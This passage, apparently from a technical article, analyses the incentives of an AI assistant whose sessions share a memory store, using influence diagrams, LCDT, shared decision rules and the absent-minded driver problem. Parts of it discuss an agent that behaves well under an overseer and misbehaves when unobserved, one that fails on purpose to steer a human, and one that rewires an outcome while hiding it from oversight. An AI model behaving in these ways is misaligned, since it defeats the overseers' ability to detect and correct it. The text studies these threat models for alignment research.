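LCDT's cut is the same deletion that separated notes that inform from notes that change the situation, so it removes the incentive to write the first kind but may leave the incentive to write the second. If the store holds a settings file that switches off the payment tests by itself, an LCDT session still has a reason to edit the file, because the path from the edit to U2 doesn't run through any other decision.

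The post tests LCDT on several small problems. In one, an agent earns points for matching a human's choices over a series of rounds. If the agent has failed in every earlier round, the human copies it in the last one, and otherwise the human chooses at random. The last round is worth so much that an agent using ordinary causal decision theory fails on purpose until then. An LCDT agent assumes that its earlier answers can't affect the human's last choice, so it answers every round as well as it can.

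In another problem, an agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer checks its actions, or in deployment, where nobody does. An agent that planned around the overseer might behave well until it had a chance to misbehave undetected. The LCDT agent misbehaves in both settings, so the developers can catch it during training.

### Objections to LCDT and the replies

Hubinger and Shimi acknowledge that an LCDT agent loses some capabilities. It has no reason to ask a person to open a door. If its reward depends on a human's approval, it is indifferent between all its actions, because it assumes that none of them can affect the human's verdict. They argue that LCDT agents could still be valuable and competitive as systems that imitate a trustworthy decision process. An imitator has to predict what the process would do, but it doesn't have to influence anyone. This argument doesn't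 help with a memory store, whose main purpose is usually to influence later sessions.

One commenter argued that the altered model can be incoherent. If an LCDT agent burns someone's kite, it must still predict that the person will fly the kite with the same probability as before, even though it knows the kite no longer exists. Hubinger accepted this consequence, but replied that the agent uses the altered model only to make decisions and can keep an accurate model for learning. The commenter who works with causal influence diagrams added that the altered model would still produce a score for every action, though some scores might be strange. In this case, the agent might imagine the person going through the motions of flying an invisible kite.

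Strange scores can lead to harmful actions. The first commenter suggested that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes its future self will act the same way regardless. By the same reasoning, an assistant with even a slight preference for a tidy store might erase all its notes. Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, a weaker aim than giving it good goals. An agent that would delete itself would do so in training, where its developers could see and correct the problem. The commenter accepted that LCDT might prevent deception but doubted that such an agent could be trained to behave well, because it would trade any amount of harm to other agents' decisions for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger answered that an agent whose goal was to imitate a well-behaved process would not delete itself, because that process wouldn't.

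Another objection is that an agent can control the result of someone's choice without affecting the choice. If a person is about to press button A, the agent can swap the wiring so that A does what B did before. LCDT permits this because the path from the wiring to the outcome doesn't run through the person's decision. The reply was that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so an overseer could discover it. The commenter largely agreed, but worried that training would remove the tricks people noticed and leave the ones they missed.

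LCDT also doesn't rule out long-term plans. An agent might start to build a factory because it expects its later self to finish the job. Suppose session 1 can spend 0.2 on a script that will add 1 to session 2's score if session 2 runs it. Under LCDT, session 1 treats the probability that session 2 will run the script as fixed, but still counts the script's effect on the score. Session 1 therefore writes the script if that probability is above 0.2. The plan depends on what the agent assumes about its later choices, and the post doesn't settle where that assumption should come from. Another commenter noted that an agent which expected to do nothing in future would make no such plans, but might also be unable to think through a problem in several steps. Shimi and Hubinger again rely on imitation here, and concede that planning is a problem if people want an LCDT agent to solve tasks directly.

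Finally, LCDT works only if the agent's model correctly labels which parts of the world are decisions. Hubinger and Shimi warn that all its guarantees disappear if the agent models a person as a collection of mechanical parts, none of which counts as an agent. A memory system would raise this problem constantly. If session 1 models session 2 as ordinary software that turns text into actions, LCDT makes no cut at A2. Session 1 then treats session 2 as a fixed reader and again has a reason to write whatever will make session 2 act as session 1 wants.

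## Sessions that run on the same decision rule

So far, session 1's rule and session 2's rule could vary independently. The rules of real sessions of one assistant are less independent, because the sessions usually load the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Training that makes the assistant more likely to leave good notes does so in every session, so the assistant is also more likely to find good notes when it starts work. This can give it a reason to write them even if each session is judged only on its own score.

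### Mechanised graphs

A *mechanised graph* gives every ordinary node in an influence diagram an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the node responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule, and the mechanism of any other node is its probability distribution. In the running example, the mechanism of F sets the 50 percent chance that the tests are unreliable, and the mechanism of M1 makes the store copy the note. W1 and A2 each have a rule node as their mechanism.

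An arrow from a mechanism to a rule node means that the rule strategically relies on that mechanism. W1 and A2 rely on each other, so arrows run both ways between their rule nodes. The second layer can contain cycles like this one, although the ordinary nodes must form an acyclic graph.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) represents a shared rule as a single rule node with arrows to several decisions. Each arrow stands for a separate random draw. If the shared rule is "leave a warning with probability 0.3", one session may leave a warning while another doesn't. This suits language models, whose output is usually partly random. Two sessions with identical inputs have the same chance of writing any given note, but they may write different ones.

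Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same options and the same possible observations. W1 and A2 meet this condition in the model, since each observes a 0 or 1 and chooses a 0 or 1. If they shared a rule, they would always agree on the code. "Copy what you see" gives one of the two codes from earlier and "reverse what you see" gives the other, each with an expected total of 0.9. But a real assistant can tell a test report from a note, and writing a warning from skipping a test, so it could use a different rule for each decision even though they meet the condition.

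The write decisions of successive sessions are better candidates for a shared rule, but shared weights don't guarantee one in the modeler's sense. The weights define one function from the whole input to the output, and if every prompt contains the date, that function could in principle behave differently each day. A single rule node is a good approximation when the sessions get the same kind of input and training has given the assistant no reason to tell them apart.

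### Forgetfulness and absent-mindedness

Fox and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent's memory can fail. A *forgetful* agent no longer remembers an earlier observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, but has a separate rule for each decision. An *absent-minded* agent can't tell whether it has already made the decision, so it has to use the same rule each time.

Two coin games illustrate the difference. In the first, a forgetful Bob submits a move in advance and has to confirm it on the day, when he no longer remembers what he chose. In the second, an absent-minded Bob decides whether to turn over a coin that starts heads up. If he leaves it, he later sees heads again, can't remember having decided, and decides a second time. The ordinary graphs of the two games are identical, but the mechanised graph has two rule nodes for the forgetful Bob and one for the absent-minded Bob.

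Under the same-agent reading, the running example involves forgetfulness, because session 2 has no access to F. An assistant that starts each session with the same prompt and an undated store is also absent-minded. This condition is common in reinforcement learning, where programs often learn one rule that depends only on the current state and apply it at every step. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) add the case of a system that another party first tests in simulation, in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. The real-world copy has no access to what the simulated copy observed, and modeling both as one agent with imperfect memory may be useful.

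### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver plans a trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and passing both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and at either one the driver can't remember whether there was an earlier one.

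Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. A random rule does better. If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the chance of getting home is p(1 − p) and the chance of reaching the motel is p², so the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. To achieve it, the driver must randomize separately at each junction. If the driver instead tossed a coin once in the bar to decide whether to exit at every junction or continue at every junction, the expected payoff could not exceed 1. Fox and colleagues show that only absent-minded agents can gain from randomizing in this way. If everyone else's behavior is fixed, an agent that is forgetful but not absent-minded always has a deterministic policy that does at least as well.

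Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external memory aids, which would make the problem easy. Suppose the driver could leave a mark that is visible at the next junction. The rule "if there is no mark, leave one and continue; if there is a mark, exit" would always get the driver home. The driver still uses one rule at both junctions, but the mark gives that rule different inputs. A memory store can do the same for an assistant that uses one rule in every session. In this example, one bit of memory raises the best expected payoff from 4/3 to 4, a gain of 8/3.

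### One action or the whole rule

The puzzle begins when the driver reaches a junction and reconsiders. With p = 2/3, a driver who makes the trip many times reaches the second junction twice for every three times he reaches the first. So at any junction, it seems reasonable for him to believe there is a 3/5 probability that it is the first.

Suppose the driver treats the choice as a new rule for this junction and any later one. Continuing with probability p is then worth 4p − 3p² at the first junction and 4 − 3p at the second. Weighted by the driver's probabilities of being at each junction, 3/5 and 2/5, the total is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original rule. So the driver wants to abandon the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened. Switching rules would also change the probabilities of being at each junction. The only rule the driver would not want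 to change after this kind of review is to continue with probability 4/9, and that rule is worth only about 1.19 when evaluated in the bar.

Now suppose the driver treats the choice as a single action and expects to follow the old rule at any later junction. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first junction, since the old rule then leads home a third of the time and to the motel otherwise, and 1 at the second. Its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, the same as exiting, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

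Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, defend the single-action view and conclude that there is no paradox. They argue that a driver at one junction can't determine what happens at the other, and can coordinate the two only in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that this requires assuming the driver believes a change of action is a one-off, even though the same situation may come up again a few minutes later. They see both views as plausible and neither as correct for every problem.

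The assumption matters for a driver whose rule is always to exit. This driver knows that any junction they reach must be the first. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a driver using single-action reasoning expects that if they continue now, they will follow the old rule at the next junction, exit, and get home. But if the same reasoning leads them to continue at the next junction too, they end up at the motel.

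Wei Dai, in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver shouldn't recompute the best plan at each junction and carry it out. The post notes that a rule can pass the single-action test without being the best plan. If the driver can't randomize, no rule passes the test, even though "always continue" is still the best plan. One commenter found the error in the calculation that led the driver to abandon the plan. The calculation counts a trip through both junctions twice, although the driver receives the payoff for that trip only once.

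Tewolde and colleagues describe two combinations of choice and belief that avoid the conflict. An agent that chooses a single action should count every junction separately, which gives the 3/5 above. An agent that chooses a whole rule should count each trip once and divide that trip's probability among the junctions it passes. The expected payoff at a junction is then 4p − 3p², the same as in the bar. The best plan is consistent with both combinations.

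The choice also affects how hard a problem is to solve. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Rules that pass the single-action test correspond to the points where gradient methods, which improve a rule in small steps, may stop. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared ways of finding such points on 61 problems, some involving tests of AI agents in simulation. Methods based on regret matching, which shifts probability toward actions that would have done better so far, consistently beat standard gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude.

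### A rule that pays when no single note does

The driver can't improve on the best plan by changing the action at just one junction, because the actions at both junctions count toward the same final payoff. This isn't guaranteed for sessions that each have their own score.

Suppose a long series of sessions shares one rule. Each session reads the previous note, which is 1 if it is useful and 0 if it is blank, and then writes its own. A useful note saves the reader work worth 1, and writing one uses up effort worth 0.2. Session 5's score is therefore

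U5 = M4 − 0.2 × W5.

The utility here is session-only. Nothing session 5 writes can affect M4, so writing 0 is always better by 0.2, and the write has no control incentive on any note.

The result changes if we compare whole rules and let each one produce its own inputs. An assistant that always writes 1 finds a 1 in every session after the first and averages 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while one that always writes 0 always finds a 0 and averages 0.

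Let π be the rule, x the note a session reads and w the note it writes. The two objectives are

J_given(π) = E[x − 0.2w], with x drawn from d and w drawn from π(x),

J_own(π) = E[x − 0.2w], with x drawn from d_π and w drawn from π(x).

J_given and J_own differ only in the distribution of inputs. J_given uses the same distribution d whatever rule we are testing, while J_own uses d_π, the long-run distribution of notes that the rule produces. The table gives both averages for the four deterministic rules, taking d to be half 1s and half 0s.

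| Rule | J_given | J_own |
|---|---|---|
| Always write 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always write 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Copy the note | 0.4 | 0 or 0.8, depending on the first note |
| Write the opposite | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Random rules can't average more than 0.8 over a long run. The share of 1s that sessions read equals the share they write over that run, so if that share is m, the average score is m − 0.2m = 0.8m.

In the mechanised graph, the incentive comes from the shared rule node, Π. No path leads from W5 through a note to U5, but Π has an arrow to every write, which creates the path Π → W4 → M4 → U5. If we treat the choice of rule as the decision, the usual definition of a control incentive applies. Under "always write 1", session 5 scores 0.8. If M4 instead had the value that "always write 0" would have given it, session 5 would still write its own note and would score −0.2. So the choice of rule has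 a control incentive on the notes even though no single write does.

The same happens with notes that only provide information. In a chain of sessions based on the running example, each session learns a new fact that the next one needs. Sessions average 0.9 each under a shared rule of recording the fact and following the previous note, and 0.5 under a rule of never writing. Yet any one session could gain 0.1 on average by leaving its own note blank.

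Which objective applies depends on what training compares. Suppose a developer compares two versions of the assistant, one that always writes notes and one that never does. The version that never writes will score higher if both are tested on the same collection of saved memory stores, but the version that always writes will score higher if each is given its own store and run for a month.

Letting the assistant generate its own inputs isn't enough to make J_own the objective. If an assistant writes 1 with probability p, whatever it reads, raising p by 0.1 raises the long-run average by 0.08, because better inherited notes add 0.1 and extra writing subtracts 0.02. A training method that credits each write only with the score of its own session counts only the 0.02 loss, so it lowers p. The assistant's scores then fall as its store empties, even though each update raises the score for any fixed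 set of inherited notes.

### Experiments with short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues built this conflict into the test described earlier, in which cooperating lowers the reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. After a constant deduction of 0.5, always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5. In the basic version, the learner observes nothing and its rule is a single number, the probability of defecting. This learner is absent-minded in the sense of Fox and colleagues.

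The table shows how the result depended on the learning method. REINFORCE is a simple gradient method that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Population-based training, the selection among learners mentioned earlier, here replaces the worst fifth of them after every T steps.

| Method | What it compares | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Actions, by the reward at the same step | Almost none |
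| REINFORCE with population-based training | Learners, by the reward at the last of T steps | Often high in large populations with short intervals, even with T = 1 |
| REINFORCE with a second REINFORCE loop around it | Parameters, by the total reward over T steps | Only with T above 1 |
| Q-learning | Actions, by their average reward so far | Mostly cooperative in 10 of 30 runs, after a special start |

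The second REINFORCE loop favored cooperation because it optimized over a longer horizon. A longer horizon can't explain the result for population-based training with T = 1, where selection used the reward from just one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection exploited the same correlation between a learner's present and previous actions that misled the Q-learning program.

In their example, five cooperators each earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, because its own previous action was to cooperate. Selection then replaces a second learner with a copy of it. At the next step, the new defector earns 0.5, but the original defector earns −0.5 because its previous action was now to defect. Selection replaces the original, as the worst performer, with a copy of the new defector. Defection therefore stays at two learners out of five instead of taking over.

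The three cooperative Q-learning runs out of five mentioned earlier depended on how the program was started. The researchers gave it one artificial memory of defecting and earning −0.5, and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. Once cooperation was established, however, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

A second test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Plain learners made the best guess, while those with population-based training often gave up accuracy at the current step to make later predictions easier.

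Moving learners between copies of the environment was only a partial remedy, since populations of ten with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping works by making the inherited action come from a different learner's rule, so the mechanised graph suggests that it would not help with assistant sessions that all run the same weights. If a developer shuffles memory stores among a thousand such sessions, each one still inherits a note produced by its own rule, and the correlation remains.

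Later discussion has focused on the difference between selecting actions and selecting whole decision rules, or policies. In the comments on *Open Problems with Myopia*, one reader expects current policy-gradient methods to teach reward-seeking systems to defect, given suitable training environments, but thinks that selecting among whole policies could produce some collusion. Another cites the experiments as a reason to doubt that rewards alone can make a system short-sighted. The learners in the two tests had only a few adjustable numbers, so the results show that the effect is possible but not how strong it would be in a language model.

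### What choosing an action and choosing a rule assume

An assistant that can reason about its own situation might reach the cooperative rule without any selection among rules. Whether it does depends on its *decision theory*, its way of working out what would follow from each option. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the main theories as different calculations on a mechanised graph. In the notation used here, an agent that chooses an action W by its causal effects maximizes

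E[U | do(W = w), observations],

where "do" marks an intervention. An agent that chooses a rule maximizes

E[U | do(Π = π)].

The first calculation, from causal decision theory, cuts the arrow from the rule to the action, so the action carries no information about what the same rule did elsewhere. It also takes everything the agent has seen as given. The second calculation changes the rule and everything that depends on it, and does not use what the agent has seen.

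MacDermott and colleagues use a variant of Newcomb's problem to show why ignoring observations can lead to better outcomes. A person faces two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time expected the person to take only that box on seeing it full, and is empty otherwise. Someone who chooses an action after seeing the million will take both boxes, since the money is already there. But the predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the box empty, so people who reason this way expect about $11,000, while people who follow the rule "take one box if it is full" expect about $990,000.

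A session that has just read a useful note is in a similar position. The note is already there, and the session saves 0.2 by leaving nothing in return. To reach the rule "always write 1", the session has to choose a rule and stop treating the note it has read as settled. MacDermott and colleagues stress that both changes are necessary.

The effect of changing the rule also depends on how causation is understood. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with two players whose identical source code produces the same policy for both. On a physical understanding, changing one player's compiled policy leaves the other's unchanged. A *logical* understanding instead treats the change as one to what the code produces wherever it runs, so both players' policies change. *Functional decision theory* combines the logical understanding with the choice of a rule. MacDermott and colleagues caution that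 nobody has a formal account of how an agent could learn the effects of such logical changes, even in principle.

In *evidential decision theory*, an agent evaluates each action by what it would be evidence for, without using interventions. A session that hasn't yet read the previous note can treat its own decision to write 1 as evidence that the last session also wrote 1. The table applies these theories to the note example, assuming the session is certain that every session follows the same deterministic rule.

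| What the session chooses | Writes, before reading the previous note | Writes, after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| An action, by its causal effects | 0 | 0 |
| An action, by what it is evidence for | 1 | 0 |
| A rule, if only this session's copy changes | 0 | 0 |
| A rule, if every session's copy changes | 1 | 1 |

For a training process, the last row requires no unusual idea of causation, because changing the weights before a series of sessions physically changes what all of them do. The difficulty arises only for a session in progress, which can't change what the previous session wrote. To predict the effect of training, a developer can therefore ask what the training compares, without settling which decision theory is correct. But if the trained assistant deliberates about its notes, its decision theory matters too. MacDermott and colleagues point out that earlier work on incentives assumed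 causal decision theory, and that agents with other decision theories will face different incentives.

*Open Problems with Myopia* gives an example in which an agent cares only about reward in the present episode. Pressing a button adds 1 to that reward but subtracts 10 from the next episode's. If the agent judges actions by their causal effects, pressing is always better. But if it expects its predecessor to have reasoned the same way, it compares 1 − 10 = −9 for pressing with 0 for refraining, so it doesn't press and acts as if it aimed to benefit its successor.

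Causal reasoning about a single action can lead to the same behavior if the agent is unsure which session it is in. Suppose an assistant cares only about session 5's score and thinks it equally likely that it is in session 4 or session 5. Writing 1 adds 1 to that score if it is in session 4 and subtracts 0.2 if it is in session 5, for an expected gain of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies this sort of reasoning for agents with a single overall utility. Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown that, for exact copies with suitable beliefs about their location, choosing each action causally is compatible with the best plan made in advance.

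Cooper and colleagues extend the result to cases where the other decision-maker is only similar to the agent, as when a company updates the model between sessions. Suitable beliefs exist whenever the other's rule varies smoothly with the agent's own. If the other's rule changes in sudden jumps as the agent's varies, then in some cases no reasonable way of assigning such beliefs works. For example, a jump could arise if the company replaced any version of the assistant that left notes in fewer than half its sessions.

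## When later sessions have reason to respond to what was written

Whether or not two sessions share a rule, the later one has a reason to act on a note only if the earlier one wrote it in a way that carries information. Let a be the probability that session 1 writes a 1 when the tests are unreliable, and b the probability that it writes a 1 when they are reliable. As before, r1 and r0 are the probabilities that session 2 skips the tests after reading a 1 and after reading a 0. Session 2's expected score is then

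E[U2] = 1/2 + (a − b)(r1 − r0)/2.

If session 1 encodes F, with a = 1 and b = 0, session 2's only best rule is to follow the note, so there is a response incentive on M1. There is also a response incentive on F, even though session 2 never sees it, because changing F would change the note and therefore the decision. If session 1 always writes 0, a and b are equal and the second term is zero. Every rule then scores 0.5, including rules that ignore the store, so there is no response incentive.

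Between these extremes, any difference between a and b creates a response incentive, and seeing the note is worth |a − b|/2 to session 2. Both results depend on F having even odds. Suppose the tests are unreliable 80 percent of the time, and session 1 leaves a warning in 70 percent of those cases and in 10 percent of the others. If there is no warning, the tests are still unreliable with probability 0.24/0.42, or about 57 percent. Session 2 should therefore skip them whether or not it finds a warning, so there is no response incentive even though the note is informative.

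With a writing penalty of 0.2, session 1 encodes F under both optimal policies, so the response incentive on M1 is A-optimal. With a penalty of 1.2, session 1 writes 0 under every optimal policy, so the response incentive is not E-optimal, although the control incentive for W1 on M1 was E-optimal. Session 1 can therefore have a control incentive on a store that session 2 has no reason to read, as long as session 2 would still follow a warning.

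### Solving the last decision first

The formula contains a product because W1 and A2 rely on each other, so we have to solve them together. Tewolde and colleagues show that every decision problem with imperfect recall amounts to maximizing a polynomial of this general kind, whose variables are the probabilities that make up the rules. In some diagrams, however, the decisions need not be solved together.

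The condition for this uses the rule nodes of the mechanised graphs above, here without any arrows between them. A diagram is *soluble* if its decisions have an order D1, D2, ..., Dn that meets the following requirement for every Di: given Di and its observations, the rule nodes of all earlier decisions are d-separated from every utility node that Di can affect. In symbols,

Π1, ..., Πi−1 ⊥ U(Di) | Di, observations of Di.

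Solubility, also called *sufficient recall*, means that someone choosing at Di gains nothing from being told which rules the agent used earlier. An agent that forgets nothing always has sufficient recall, and so does one that forgets only what is no longer useful. Carey gives an example in which the second decision lacks an observation from the first, but that observation carries no further information about the only score the second decision can affect.

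*Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2000), a companion to Lauritzen and Nilsson's pig-breeder paper, describes how to solve such diagrams. The method starts with the last decision and assumes that the agent makes all the others uniformly at random. It finds the best rule under that assumption, fixes it, turns the decision into a chance node and moves to the decision before it. Nilsson and Lauritzen prove that in a soluble diagram, the rule found at each step is best whatever the rules at earlier decisions are.

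The method fails on the running example. If session 1 writes at random, a equals b, and every rule for session 2 looks equally good. We might then pick "always run the tests", and the procedure would end at the no-communication equilibrium, with an expected total of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

We can confirm with d-separation that neither order of the two decisions works:

- **W1 before A2.** Session 1's rule node must be d-separated from U2, given A2 and M1. The path Π1 → W1 ← F → U2 is open, because arrows meet head to head at W1 and session 2 knows M1, which W1 affects. Nothing session 2 knows blocks the path at F.
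- **A2 before W1.** Session 2's rule node must be d-separated from both scores, given W1 and F. The path Π2 → A2 → U2 is open, because session 1 doesn't know what session 2 will choose.

### Removing useless links

When a diagram has several decisions, the modeler uses d-separation to find useless links, called nonrequisite links, and deletes them one at a time. Each deletion changes the graph, so the modeler retests the remaining links after each one until no more can be deleted.

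Nilsson and Lauritzen show that the order in which links are deleted does not affect the final graph, and that the deletions do not change the best attainable expected utility. In a soluble diagram, a single pass from the last decision to the first is enough. The deletions also preserve the best attainable expected utility in insoluble diagrams, and *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) notes that the procedure takes polynomial time. The paper gives an example in which every link from one decision to the next can be removed.

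Suppose session 2 can see F directly, which adds an arrow from F to A2 in the running example. The diagram is now soluble with W1 before A2, because knowing F blocks the path from session 1's rule node through F to U2, and knowing M1 blocks the path through the store. The procedure first deletes M1 → A2, because the note has no open path to U2 given F and A2 and is therefore useless to session 2.

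When session 2 read the store, W1 could affect U2, so F could be useful to session 1. With M1 → A2 deleted, W1 affects only the penalty for writing. F is d-separated from U1 given W1, so the link F → W1 can also be removed. Session 1 therefore has no use for what it found out about the tests, and this follows from the graph alone, whatever the probabilities and utilities are.

The same reasoning applies to instructions. Suppose the user edits the store to say "Always run the payment tests", but session 2 can see whether the tests are reliable and its score depends only on making the right choice. Session 2 then doesn't need the edit, and some optimal policies ignore it. If the user's rating also depends on whether session 2 obeys, the edit has its own arrow to the score, and the procedure keeps the link from the store. An instruction can also matter because it may carry information about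 the reward. For this reason, the procedure deletes nothing when van Merwijk and colleagues apply it to an AI system that receives suggested actions from a person.

### A test that misses nothing in soluble diagrams

Nilsson and Lauritzen showed that the links this procedure deletes never matter. In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for observations of chance nodes in soluble diagrams. If the link from a chance node X to a decision D survives the procedure, X has positive value of information for D in some model with that graph. No graphical test could therefore delete more of these links without sometimes deleting one that matters. Van Merwijk and colleagues have added the procedure to PyCID, an open-source Python library for influence diagrams.

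The theorem concerns materiality, which for an observation is the same as an A-optimal response incentive. If some optimal policy ignored the observation, removing the link would not lower the maximum expected utility.

The theorem can cover a note that changes the later situation. In the altered example, M1 → U2 replaces F → U2, so session 2 scores 1 if its answer matches the contents of the store. With W1 before A2, every path from session 1's rule node to U2 runs through M1, which session 2 knows. The diagram is therefore soluble, and session 2 doesn't need to know how session 1 chose its note, because the note itself determines the right answer. The link M1 → A2 remains, so the store can be material.

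Session 2's observation of the store isn't material with the numbers used earlier, because session 1 always writes 0 and session 2 can answer 0 without reading it. But suppose a fault flips the stored value a quarter of the time. Session 2 then scores 1 if it reads the store and 0.75 on average if it doesn't, so reading is worth 0.25.

### Remembering a predictable choice

The version without the fault shows why the theorem leaves out observations of past *decisions*. Suppose session 1 picks a file format for the company's invoices, and session 2 scores 1 if it uses the same format. Session 2 sees the choice directly, so the arrows are W1 → A2, W1 → U2 and A2 → U2. The procedure keeps the link W1 → A2 because W1 affects the score. But van Merwijk and colleagues point out that remembering the first decision never has any value in a graph like this. At least one optimal policy always picks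 the same format in session 1, such as CSV, so session 2 can use that format without checking.

Lee and Bareinboim published a test in 2020 that detects this case. The test assumes a deterministic policy, so it treats a decision as known whenever everything the agent observed at that decision is known. Session 1 observed nothing, so session 2 can work out what session 1 chose. If session 1 had chosen the format after seeing which one the customer uses, session 2 could not work out the choice, and remembering it could be valuable.

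The assumption that session 2 can predict session 1's choice may not hold for a language model. If session 1 picks between two formats at random and session 2 copies the choice, they still score 1 every time, so this policy is also optimal. If session 1 kept choosing at random but session 2 didn't check its choice, session 2 would score only 0.5 on average. The response incentive on the earlier choice is therefore E-optimal but not A-optimal. A developer can remove session 2's need to check by telling every session to use CSV.

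### Why messages usually fall outside the test

A note is useful as a message when the writer has seen something relevant to the reader's score that the reader can't see. The same conditions open the path from the writer's rule node, through the write and the hidden fact, to the reader's score. The reverse order also fails if the writer's utility includes that score, because the best message depends on how the reader will react. So a diagram in which sessions use notes as messages is typically insoluble, and the 2022 theorem won't apply to it.

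This difficulty arises only when both rules are open to choice. If the modeler knows how session 1 writes its notes, W1 can become a chance node, leaving A2 as the only decision, and the single-decision test is complete. The same is true if the system logs the test results automatically and session 1 writes nothing. A developer who asks how training will affect the whole system can't treat W1 as a chance node, because training may change the code along with the response to it.

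The link-removal procedure is still safe in the insoluble running example, but it deletes no links, because F has a direct arrow to U2 and the note has an open path to U2 through W1 and F. It is less clear what we can prove from the surviving links than it would be in a soluble diagram.

### What researchers have proved for insoluble diagrams

In their 2024 paper, which analyzes the running example without its memory node, Carey and colleagues prove that every observation in a graph can be material if three conditions hold:

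- Every decision can affect the outcome.
- Every observation has an open path to the outcome, given the decision that uses it and that decision's other observations.
- For every decision D and every observation Z that it uses, D's rule node has an open path to the outcome, given all decisions other than Z and all their observations other than Z. Any decision that one can work out from these counts as given too.

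The last condition requires, roughly, that Z could provide D with information that the agent's other decisions and observations would not. It holds if session 2 reads W1 directly. W1 is then the observation in question, so only A2 is given, and a path runs from A2's rule node to A2, back to W1, back to F and on to the outcome. The condition fails once M1 is a separate chance node, because W1 is then given and blocks the path from the store back to F.

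The theorem thus covers only one of the two ways of drawing the example, although both describe the same situation. This doesn't matter here, because one model is enough to show that a graph permits materiality, and the running example is such a model. With a writing penalty of 0.2, the best expected total is 0.9 with the link M1 → A2 and 0.5 without it, so the link adds 0.4. If the theorem failed to cover a larger diagram for which nobody had found a suitable set of numbers, we would not know whether that graph permits materiality.

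The conditions must hold for all decisions and observations, not just the link in question, because information often has to pass through other decisions before it affects a score, and the sessions making those later decisions need their own reasons to pass it on. Van Merwijk and colleagues encountered this problem in soluble diagrams, and a version of their construction applies to the billing assistant.

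Suppose the company has two payment systems, each equally likely to be working or broken, and a customer who is equally likely to use either. Session 1 picks one system to test. Session 2 reads which system was tested and the result, learns which system the customer uses, and files a report that names one system and its condition. If the report earns 1 for naming the customer's system and 0 otherwise, regardless of the condition it states, telling session 1 which system the customer uses has no value. Session 2 will know anyway, and has no reason to let session 1's choice affect the report.

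In this version, the report earns another 1 for stating the condition correctly. If session 1 is told which system the customer has, it tests that system and the report earns 2. If it isn't told, it tests the wrong system half the time. Session 2 then has to guess the condition of the customer's system, so the report earns 1.5 on average in those cases. The overall average is (2 + 1.5)/2 = 1.75. Telling session 1 which system the customer has is now worth 0.25, only because session 2 now has a reason to use the test result.

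A session may have no reason to write a note for a later session if a session in between has no reason to pass it on. Suppose each write replaces the whole store, so a warning from session 1 reaches session 3 only if session 2 copies it. If copying lowers session 2's score and session 2 writes only to maximize that score, it leaves the warning out. Session 1 then has no reason to write the warning for session 3's benefit, even if session 1's utility includes session 3's score.

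A further difficulty with insoluble diagrams is that an earlier decision may pass on so much information that a later observation becomes redundant. Suppose somebody else tests one of the two payment systems, chosen at random. Session 1 sees which system was tested and the result, and leaves a note. Session 2 chooses either system, reports its condition, and earns 1 if it is right. If the note has room for both facts, session 2 gains nothing from seeing which system was tested. If the note can hold only one bit, session 1 can use it for the result, and seeing which system was tested then raises session 2's expected score from 0.75 to 1. Carey and colleagues generalize this approach in their proof by building tasks that need more bits than the other decisions can carry.

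### What remains unproved

Carey and colleagues investigated whether Lee and Bareinboim's test, the strongest available for insoluble diagrams, is complete. The test rules out an observation if the diagram's variables meet several conditions. Carey and colleagues proved that one of these conditions is indispensable, since any observation may be material in a graph where no observation can satisfy it. They couldn't prove the same for the remaining conditions.

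The obstacle is that policies can hide information in places the proof doesn't account for. In one of the paper's graphs, a decision could learn the value of an observation from other variables. After noise was added and those variables were restricted in what they revealed, the observation did help, but only slightly, raising the best expected utility from 10.95 to 10.99. When two more decisions were added to the graph, they could reveal the missing bit by whether they agreed or differed, while still doing the job the model had assigned to them. The best policy then scored 11 without the observation. Another model on the same graph might still make the observation material, but nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

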